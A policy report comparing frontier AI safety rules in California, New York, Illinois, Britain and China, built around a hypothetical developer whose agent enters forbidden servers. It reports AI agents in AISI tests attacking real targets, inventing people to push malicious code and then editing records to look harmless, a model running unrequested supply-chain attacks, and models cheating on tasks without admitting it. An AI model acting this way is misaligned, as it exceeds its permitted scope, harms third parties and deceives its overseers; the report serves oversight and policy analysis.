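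The last two concern what a model does on its own, so SB 53 covers alignment, but only where the harm could be catastrophic. Larkmoor could therefore reasonably leave its agent's tendency to enter forbidden servers out of the assessment.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Loss of control counts as one if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception can count even if it hurts nobody. The conditions for deception are the same as in the FRONTIER Act bill, including the exemption for tests designed to provoke it.

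The narrow definition leaves out events an alignment auditor would want to know about. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no injuries were reported. Unless the damage reached the catastrophic level, an incident like that would count only if the agents had deceived their developer in the way the law describes. It would not count if they had openly ignored their limits.

### What New York adds

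New York's RAISE Act originally differed from California's law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed with the legislature to rewrite it on California's model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the new version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

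New York's thresholds and its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident match California's. The two states also require frameworks to cover the same ten topics. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks as identical, but the text published by the New York State Senate (2026) is slightly stricter. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York could use this wording to reject a framework full of generalities.

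New York also has a new office in its Department of Financial Services dedicated to supervising large developers. They must file a disclosure statement with this office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's name, New York offices, contact people and main owners. For a private company, the main owners are those who hold a stake of 5 per cent or more, or have held one in the past five years. Developers renew the statement every two years and share the cost of running the office. A developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day.

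This registration gives the state a public list of the developers it supervises, which California lacks. It is not a licence, because the office doesn't assess the model and has no legal ground to refuse a company whose paperwork is complete.

The office's power to make rules could matter more in the long run. It may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency, such as sharing plans and protocols. It could probably use this power to make developers publish the results of tests for deception or unprompted break-ins. It would have a weaker case for requiring outside audits, because the law's examples all concern information that a developer hands over. A rule that let inspectors onto a developer's premises would invite a lawsuit.

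New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as in California, and up to $3 million for each later one. It also sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. New York has better means of asking for information than California, but the RAISE Act has no whistleblower chapter of its own, so employees who volunteer information have less protection.

### Illinois's yearly audit

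Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. It copies most of California's law, including the thresholds, but also requires frontier developers to undergo an annual independent compliance audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes this as the first such requirement in American law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats the law as a sign of a wider shift from self-reporting by developers to verification by others.

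The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The company chooses and pays the auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result.

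These conditions rule out the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor's wish to be hired again could still affect its judgment. The law also doesn't define "financial interest". An auditor who owned shares in Larkmoor would clearly have one, but a consultancy that sold Larkmoor's products to its own clients might argue that it did not. No state body licenses the auditors, and the requirement to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" gives little guidance because the field has hardly any.

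Larkmoor must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor then writes a report on whether the company has substantially complied, where it has materially deviated and why, and how well its internal controls work. The report must also describe the method and the information reviewed and list any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

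Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, which supervises the law, also get the redacted copy. They can ask the company for access to the report, but the company can redact that version too. This is odd because the law elsewhere exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected the state to obtain some. Officials who can read only what the public reads are unlikely to notice if a company has removed too much.

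### Whether the auditor must test the model

Illinois's AI safety law requires an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section covers the framework, the release report, summaries of internal risk assessments, and honest statements about all of these. It does not require the auditor to run the model or the company to provide a version for testing. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) likewise describes an audit of compliance and an assessment of the internal controls that support it. Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* describes the law in broader terms than the statute supports, as enabling "independent inspections of AI systems".

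The result of Larkmoor's audit therefore depends on what the company has promised in its framework. Suppose the framework requires 200 test runs before every release, and a director's approval if the agent breaks in on more than 1% of them. If the staff count 3 break-ins and release the agent without asking the director, the auditor would report a material deviation. The auditor can give Larkmoor a clean report if the framework doesn't mention such a test and nobody runs one.

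The auditor can still catch a developer that reported only its best runs, because checking whether the company's public statements are misleading lets them compare a published summary with the full results. They can also find out whether the people responsible for safety had any real authority, since the report must assess how the company has empowered its senior staff. If Larkmoor had promised an outside alignment evaluation, the auditor would check whether it took place.

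The "materials" in the Illinois law could arguably include the model itself when the auditor can't verify a claim without it. An auditor who wanted to rerun one of Larkmoor's tests could argue this, but the company would have good grounds to refuse, because every example in the statute is a document. Even the lowest of the AI Assurance Levels gives auditors several versions of the model to test. Illinois requires less access to the model than that, though its auditors may see more of the company's internal records.

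The audit is also annual and not tied to the launch of a particular model, so it doesn't serve as a check before release. A company could release a new model the week after its audit and replace it ten months later, without an outsider ever looking at the records before the model's release.

### California's recognised auditors

On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws about auditors. SB 813 covers "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency has recognised as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for choosing them and procedures for suspending them. It must consider whether an applicant has skilled staff, manages conflicts of interest and can reach conclusions free of the developer's control. A recognised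 organisation may charge developers market rates, but the fee can't depend on the findings.

The law expressly does not require any developer to hire a recognised organisation or undergo an audit to operate in California. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". A company's main legal incentive to take part is that if someone sues claiming its AI system harmed them, the court can consider that the system was audited under a recognised standard. The audit doesn't settle the case.

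An earlier version of the law would have created a commission to write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The advanced standard would have included criteria for a model's safety and reliability in operation, which would have given auditors a public basis for judging its behaviour. The enacted law has no such standards. Instead, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify existing standards.

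The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. It regulates auditors more than the companies they examine. According to AGORA's *California AB 1405*, the March 2026 version would have required auditors to enrol with the state and avoid conflicts of interest, and the Government Operations Agency would have handled reports of misconduct. A 2025 version applied to audits "conducted pursuant to any state statute" that requires an audit. SB 53 does not require one, so Larkmoor could release its agent in California without an audit by a registered auditor.

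Illinois will therefore require a frontier audit, which California won't, but it won't recognise auditors as California will. Illinois could improve this by accepting only organisations on a list like California's. It can't do so in time for the first round of audits, because California's criteria may not exist until the day Illinois's audit requirement takes effect.

### Auditing a developer against its own plan

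All three states rely on an idea that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) explains the reasoning behind it. Because AI changes so quickly, lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but they leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma. Companies have much of the expertise, so the law makes them disclose evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules.

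The argument about trust is persuasive, but SB 53 provides little verification. The law gives no state body the power to test a model. Officials receive summaries, incident reports and tips from employees, and the attorney general can sue a company that lies. A false claim would probably go undetected if outsiders couldn't notice it and no employee reported it. The Carnegie paper accepts part of this criticism, since it calls for California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also leaves open how detailed a framework must be, and most of the law's value for alignment depends on that.

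John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, defends the same approach in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He considers compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up with it. Alignment testing supports his point. If a law had fixed a set of tests a few years ago, regulators might now be certifying models that behave well because they recognise those tests. A developer that writes its own plan can replace a test as soon as the test stops working.

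A developer that writes its own framework can write a weak one. The penalties encourage this, because a company can be sued for breaking a specific promise, while a vague one is nearly impossible to break. A careful company that commits to 200 test runs and a numerical limit takes on a legal risk that a careless rival avoids. It is also more likely to get an embarrassing report from the Illinois audit. The Illinois statute doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework is any good, though the federal FRONTIER Act bill would require its verifiers to do so for the largest developers.

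Several things limit how weak Larkmoor's framework can be. It must cover all ten topics, including the risk that the company's model circumvents oversight. It must also describe how Larkmoor incorporates international standards and industry best practices. Customers, journalists and researchers can compare the framework with those of other companies and would notice a thin one. If Larkmoor has signed the European code of practice, it has already written a fuller framework for the AI Office and would find it awkward to defend a weaker one at home.

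These pressures work best on well-known companies with corporate customers. They would do much less to restrain a developer that competes on price or doesn't mind bad press. They are also weak on alignment, because the required thresholds concern capabilities, and even a conscientious developer could comply without setting a limit on what its model does unprompted.

The states could fix much of this without prescribing any test. They could require every framework to state which harmful tendencies the developer looks for, how it looks for them and what result would stop a release, and leave the methods to the company. Such a rule would go out of date far more slowly than a list of tests, so Bailey's objection would have little force against it. If the Illinois auditor also had to judge whether the chosen methods could find those tendencies, a company would gain nothing by choosing poor ones.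 Auditing a developer against its own plan would then make sense. Under the current laws, such audits are a poor way to learn whether a model is safe, though they work well for catching broken promises.

### What Larkmoor files in each state

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | None | From 1 January 2027, renewed every two years | From 1 January 2027, renewed every year |
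| Safety framework | Already due, since it applies once training of a frontier model begins | From 1 January 2027, "in detail" | From 1 January 2028 |
| Release report | By 1 March 2027 | By 1 March 2027 | By 1 March 2027, on a cautious reading |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Who supervises | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Emergency Management Agency; attorney general |

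Larkmoor can use one framework for all three states if the framework meets New York's standard. It should file its disclosure statements in New York and Illinois before the release, or by 1 January if it already develops or operates the model there. It must also periodically send all three states summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

The Illinois rule on release reports seems to apply from 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, because its subsection has no start date of its own. Davis Wright Tremaine, however, lists only the disclosure statement and the whistleblower rules as starting in 2027. If the rule does apply then, it would start a year before Illinois requires the framework that the report is supposed to summarise. Larkmoor can avoid the problem by publishing its Californian report in Illinois too, with the summaries in the machine-readable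 format that Illinois requires.

Larkmoor must hire its first Illinois auditor in 2028. The statute sets no deadline for the audit, so the report may not appear until late that year, more than a year and a half after the agent went on sale. If Larkmoor wants the report to cover unprompted break-ins, it must include a test for them in its own framework.

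## The United Kingdom: a state institute that tests without a legal mandate

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body, runs frontier models before release and sometimes looks at what they do unprompted, but no law requires developers to give it access. Illinois, by contrast, will require auditors, but they may never run the model. AISI can't demand a model, delay a launch or order a repair. In September 2026 it did not get access to some new American models because the US government had asked the developers to hold them back.

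### How the institute gets its models

Under voluntary agreements, the major developers give AISI models before deployment, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. AISI has continued to add agreements, announcing on its *Blog* a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026.

Companies have reasons to agree to testing. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, puts the institute's budget at about £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, which make it easier for a company to show them an unreleased product but also limit what the public hears.

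The arrangement faltered on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to AISI first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee by letter that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

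The White House restored the UK's access to new AI models for safety tests in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. On 12 October Narayan confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

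### What it tests and what it publishes

Most of AISI's published work on frontier models concerns capabilities and safeguards. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence.

In a typical result from December 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 23 completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a set-up error had started the models further inside the network than the researchers intended. The testers had asked the models to take over the network, so the result shows skill but reveals little about alignment.

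AISI has devoted a growing share of its work to how models tend to behave. A minister told the House of Lords in February 2026 that AISI tests models against "clear red lines", including deception and self-replication, according to Westminster Brief, a website that republishes parliamentary records. AISI has published alignment evaluations of three Claude models, one of them a pre-release snapshot, and a study of whether models would sabotage safety research. One of its teams attacks the internal monitors that companies use to watch their own models.

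In July 2026 the AI Security Institute published a study of cheating, which it defined as taking a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules of a task. Every model it had examined for cheating tried to do it. Models didn't reliably admit it when asked, and their chain of thought often contained no trace of it. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a model kept to the rules just because its chain of thought contains nothing suspicious.

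No law specifies what AISI must publish or when. Some reports, such as the December 2024 one on OpenAI's o1, cover pre-release tests of a named model. Others describe only a trend or a method. Outsiders can't tell how many results stay private.

### The July runs on the live internet

AISI's best-known evidence on alignment came from a July 2026 comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The institute ran seven models on them 122 times in all. It left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

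According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the 19 unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of the runs and targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

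The overall rate of one run in twelve combines very different rates for different models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs, or about one run in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in 44 runs. But the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and accounts behind, and later agents found and used them, which made their own misconduct easier. One in five therefore can't be taken as a stable rate for Mythos 5.

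How far the agents disobeyed is also arguable. OpenAI notes that the instructions named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. But AISI had not specifically told the agents to leave the wider internet alone or to avoid manipulating people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed telling. A human security tester with the same brief would know not to deceive a stranger. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules. The faulty prompt is a partial excuse at best, since some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

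The figures don't measure the rate in ordinary use, because customers get these models with the classifiers on and few ask for an attack on a network. AISI also can't be certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

The incident also exposed weaknesses at AISI. The behaviour began on 25 July, but general security monitoring didn't detect it until 28 July because nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the evaluation. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and has since tightened its controls on internet access. On 23 October it published its own analysis of why Mythos 5 acted as it did, and it plans an outside review by METR. Anthropic also plans to assess the transcripts.

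### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

To test GPT-6 Astra before release, AISI built a simulation in which an agent could attack outside targets without affecting real ones. AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked the agent for such an attack, and the targets were outside the scope of its task. AISI again ran the tests with the classifiers off.

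GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI then tried stricter instructions that limited the agent to a list of local systems. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack, so vague instructions don't explain all the attacks.

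GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written the reply. A supervisor who answered "no" might have prevented many of the attacks, but companies buy agents largely so that nobody has to answer their questions.

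AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation. Signs that a scenario is simulated may lead a model to behave better because someone is watching, or worse because nobody can get hurt, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 29.2 per cent. AISI concluded only that the model could possibly attempt such behaviour outside a simulation, and noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block it.

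OpenAI reached a different conclusion from its own tests. The technical report it published with GPT-6 Astra describes the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. The two findings can both be true, because OpenAI sampled everyday work, while AISI drew on earlier incidents to build a situation in which models had already misbehaved. Without AISI's test, the public would have had only OpenAI's more favourable figure. A customer who wants help with ordinary programming should give more weight to OpenAI's result, and one who plans to use the model for security work should examine AISI's closely.

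### Whether a finding has changed a release

There seems to be no public case in which an AISI finding delayed or stopped a release. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and AISI published its result on 28 September. AISI may have warned the company before the launch, and the company may have adjusted its safeguards in response, but the published result doesn't show whether either happened. The most visible change after the July runs was to AISI's own procedures.

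The UK institute's work has affected safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that joint testing with the two institutes, including tests of safeguards against biological misuse, led to stronger protection in widely used products. In its most detailed example, CAISI, the American institute, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. CAISI had early access to the product but attacked the released version, so even this example shows a fix after release rather than a delayed launch.

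The evidence for these improvements comes mainly from OpenAI and British ministers, who both want the partnership to look useful. This evidence also concerns attackers who misuse a model. In the last weeks before a launch, a company can often patch a hole in a filter quickly, but correcting a model's tendency to overstep may require further training, which is much more expensive.

### The law that Labour promised

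The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. By September 2025 the government had not published a consultation, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*. That October, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told a parliamentary committee that ministers described the planned bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". In its evidence, published by UK Parliament, the institute said it expected the bill to be too narrow to deal with recent systems such as ChatGPT.

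Ministers then spoke less of a frontier law. In an April 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan wrote that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. This works for a tool that screens job applicants, because the regulator can look at the employer. It works much less well for a general-purpose agent, because every customer gets the same tendencies and none can change how the developer trained it. In July the government told the Lords that it was preparing a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

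The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill. A day later, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring narrower national security measures. In mid-September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI law to meet the "scale and seriousness" of the threats to human rights. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that the government had also rejected a legal "kill switch" for emergencies.

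The ban that ministers declined to support is in a bill from Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher. The draft in *UK ASI Security Bill*, by ControlAI, the campaign group behind the bill, would cover systems able to seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting round the armed forces, the government or the intelligence services. Because the draft defines systems by their capability, it would not require anyone to examine whether a weaker model exceeds its authority. Bills without government support rarely become law in Britain.

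The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already in the House of Lords, is a more likely vehicle. Lord Tarassenko has proposed amendments on statutory powers for AISI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. In his speech of 12 October, Narayan promised to look at how the bill could help identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in the speech.

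In November the House of Commons business committee listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any statutory power to access models, and asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The committee wants a regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and delay or prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. As of early December 2026 the government had introduced no such bill.

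### Whether a legal right of access would give better testing

Supporters of the present system believe that companies show more to a partner than to an inspector. De Zoete, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, credits AISI's "trusted relationships" for its range of models. Some evidence supports this view. Developers have switched off their filters for AISI, handed over unfinished versions and let its staff attack their internal monitors. A law drafted three years ago is unlikely to have required access to those monitors, and companies that resent an inspection tend to supply only what the law requires.

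AISI also had early access to Mythos, while US export controls delayed the European Union's testing of it for months. AISI's voluntary agreements may explain the difference, but so may Britain's close intelligence partnership with the United States. A country without that partnership could sign the same agreements and get much less access.

September showed how little security the agreements offer. On the public evidence, they failed because a third party intervened and AISI had no legal right to invoke, not because AISI and a developer quarrelled. A statute would not have secured the models for AISI, because British law can't bind the White House. But it could have barred the developers from selling them in Britain until AISI had tested them, which would have given the companies a reason to argue Britain's case in Washington. The drawback is that British customers might wait longer for new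 models, or lose them altogether if a developer decides that the market isn't worth the trouble.

Because AISI depends on developers' goodwill, it also has a motive to soften its published findings. It has resisted so far, publishing reports on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra that embarrassed two of its most important partners, but outsiders cannot check whether it softened or withheld other reports.

The Commons committee's division of labour addresses most of these worries. AISI would remain the technical partner and supply evidence, while the separate regulator would compel companies only when they refused access or ignored a serious finding. Companies might become more guarded if they knew AISI's evidence could reach a regulator, which is a real drawback. But they already share results with a government institute, and the public gets limited protection from an evaluator whose findings can never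 delay a launch.

### Larkmoor's position in Britain

Larkmoor can release its agent in Britain on 1 March 2027 without notifying anyone, publishing a framework or letting outsiders test it. It should still approach AISI well before then and offer a version without classifiers, along with the logs from the company's internal use. It should ask AISI to test the agent on the ordinary repair job with the forbidden server within reach, because AISI might otherwise spend the time measuring how well the agent can hack. If Larkmoor is an American company, the US government may want to test the model first, so a late offer could leave AISI with no time.

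Suppose AISI finds that the agent enters the server in 3 runs out of 200. Larkmoor could retrain the model, add a monitor, or launch on schedule without changes. Whether AISI could publish the result against the company's wishes would depend on their agreement.

After the launch, AISI could still test the public product with the filters on, as any customer could. If Parliament amends the cyber bill, someone may also have to report the agent's break-ins, but Polo warns that the duty might apply only to operators of essential services. In that case, a hospital that used Larkmoor's agent could have to report what the agent did, but Larkmoor would not.

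## China: compulsory testing of what a model says

A company that wants to offer a model like Larkmoor's to the public in China must assess it and file with the authorities, who can suspend a service that breaks the rules, whereas Larkmoor can launch its agent in Britain without telling anyone. Chinese standards set numerical pass marks for the assessment, which none of the European, British or American rules do. The test measures the content of the model's answers, such as whether they incite separatism or discriminate against women, so it would not show whether Larkmoor's agent enters a forbidden server without being asked.

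### Who has to file

Suppose a Chinese company licenses the model from Larkmoor and plans to open the agent to the public on 1 March 2027. The main rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), issued jointly by seven central government bodies. These include the internet regulator, called the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the economic planning commission and the police ministry. Under the Measures, the Chinese company is the provider, so it is responsible for whatever the service generates, even though Larkmoor trained the model.

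Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures don't define this phrase. It clearly fits a chatbot that discusses the news with millions of people, but an agent that only repairs software for corporate customers might fall outside it. Larkmoor's agent has a web browser and writes text on any subject, so its Chinese provider should assume it has to file.

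The Measures exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The provider could therefore run the agent on its own network for months before filing anything, which is a large gap for alignment. In the European Union, by contrast, the Commission's guidance suggests that the AI Act can apply as soon as a developer uses such a model internally.

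Larkmoor could also try to serve Chinese customers directly from abroad, but under Article 20 the CAC can have foreign services blocked by technical means if they don't meet Chinese requirements.

### From the assessment to opening day

The filing procedure relies on *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the document sets the standard for the assessment in Article 17.

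The provider can carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. For each provision, the assessor records whether the service conforms, doesn't conform, or falls outside the provision's scope, and attaches evidence. If the provider does the assessment itself, its legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the head of the legal assessment must all sign the report. The provider then submits the report with its filing.

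An application can continue after a failed item. The provider can show that it achieved the same effect by other means, or describe what it has tried and how it plans to meet the requirement later. The report's overall conclusion is then that the service partially meets the requirements. TC260 does not state how many failures the authorities will tolerate, so officials have considerable discretion.

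Article 17 doesn't make clear exactly when the service may open. It sets no date for the assessment or the filing and doesn't mention an approval. But a provider that opened without filing would breach the Measures, and the authorities can order it to suspend the service if the circumstances are serious. A sensible provider would therefore wait until the authorities had accepted its filing, so the procedure works much like a licensing requirement.

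TC260 also requires a company that builds on someone else's foundation model to use one already filed with the authorities. The 2025 version omits this rule and the instructions for the assessment report, but it doesn't expressly withdraw the earlier document. Until Larkmoor's model is filed, a Chinese provider would take a considerable legal risk by building on it.

Article 19 lets officials inspect the service once it is open. The provider must explain where the training data came from and how the algorithms work, and give any necessary technical help. Officials could use this power to examine what an agent does unprompted, but the Measures do not direct them to.

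### How the test works

The detailed test is now in a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight concern "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism and obscenity;
- nine concern discrimination, for instance by ethnicity, belief, sex or age;
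- five concern commercial wrongs, such as infringing copyright or leaking trade secrets;
- seven concern the rights of other people, including their health, reputation and privacy;
- two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance.

The provider builds three banks of questions and updates them at least once a month. The largest has at least 2,000 questions designed to bring out the 31 risks. A second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and a third has at least 500 that it should not refuse. The third bank covers China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so to pass, a model must give acceptable answers to questions about politics rather than refuse them all.

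Testers then draw random samples from the banks, including two from the first bank. People grade one of those two, which has at least 1,000 answers, and software grades the other using keywords and classification models (programs that sort text into categories). Suppose the provider gets the following results with Larkmoor's model.

| Check | Questions drawn | Limit | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
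| Answers free of all 31 risks, graded by people | 1,000 | At least 900 | 917 | Pass |
| Answers free of all 31 risks, graded by software | 1,000 | At least 900 | 934 | Pass |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 285 | 289 | Pass |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | 300 | At most 15 | 19 | Fail |

The model fails because the provider must meet every limit. It gave 83 objectionable answers in the first check, which the standard allows, but it refused four more harmless questions than the limit. The provider would probably retrain the model to be less cautious and test it again. The model might also pass a second test without retraining, because a model that refuses 6 per cent of harmless questions on average will still be within the limit on more than a quarter of random samples of 300.

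The 90 per cent limit also applies to all the risks together. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a provider could include only 50 on the promotion of terrorism, and about 25 of them would turn up in a sample of 1,000. A model that answered all 25 badly could fail another 75 questions and still pass. For risks to people's physical or mental health the minimum is only 20 questions, so a provider could overlook a dangerous weakness even more easily.

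The test is stricter than it looks because the 90 per cent limit applies to the model's original output, before any filtering. A provider therefore can't use a filter to get a failing model through the test. Auditors elsewhere often have to negotiate for a version of the model that lets them separate its behaviour from the effect of its filters.

The provider must also have people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96 per cent of them must be free of illegal or "unhealthy" content. This may be the hardest part for Larkmoor. It would have to show its Chinese partner data it regards as a trade secret, and if it collected that data without these rules in mind, it could hardly fix a failed check without retraining the model.

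The provider must organise a new assessment after an important update, which many voluntary testing agreements do not require. However, the Standardization Administration of China lets the provider decide which updates are important.

These numbers have less legal force than they seem to. The catalogue entry *GB/T 45654-2025* classes the standard as recommended rather than mandatory. The standard's main text contains the 90 per cent limit, while the limits on refusals appear only in an appendix of reference methods. In practice, as with the European code of practice, a company can use its own method if it convinces the regulator that the method is as good. CSET, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how far the stricter parts are enforceable, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies and the speed at which they replace their models.

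### What "safe" means in this test

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security. Here it mostly means that a model's answers stay within the political, legal and social limits set by the state. One could call this alignment, since the developer has to make the model conform to values the state chose. Many of those values are uncontroversial, such as not promoting terrorism or discriminating against the old, but others protect the Communist Party's hold on power. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identifies control over politically sensitive content as the main reason for China's binding AI rules up to that time.

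A question-and-answer test is a poor way to find the harmful tendencies and hidden aims that an alignment audit looks for. If a tester asks Larkmoor's model whether an AI agent should enter a server without permission, it will presumably answer no, and the answer will count as safe, but the model may still enter the server when it has a repair to finish.

Deception is even harder to find this way. Suppose the agent breaks in and then reports that it repaired the program and touched nothing else. A grader who sees only this report would find none of the 31 risks in it. The grader would need the server's logs to discover that the report is false, but the test doesn't involve a server.

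The standard's closest equivalent to an alignment check is a rule that providers must regularly inspect their models for backdoors and remove any they find. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, such as a particular phrase, that makes a model behave in a way its owner did not intend. The rule concerns concealed behaviour, but the assessor only checks that the company has a method and keeps records of using it, so a company with a poor method could pass.

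### Where loss of control appears

In its 2024 document, TC260 told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. It attached no test to this instruction, and the 2025 standard leaves the instruction out. The document closest to the filing procedure therefore lost its only explicit reference to deception by AI just as the subject was becoming more prominent in Chinese policy.

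That policy appears mainly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, published by two bodies under the CAC. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the first version, from September 2024, did not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. Version 2.0, a year later, added that such an AI's intelligence might increase suddenly, and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. China Daily (2025) quotes Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory calling the move from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control a "major leap".

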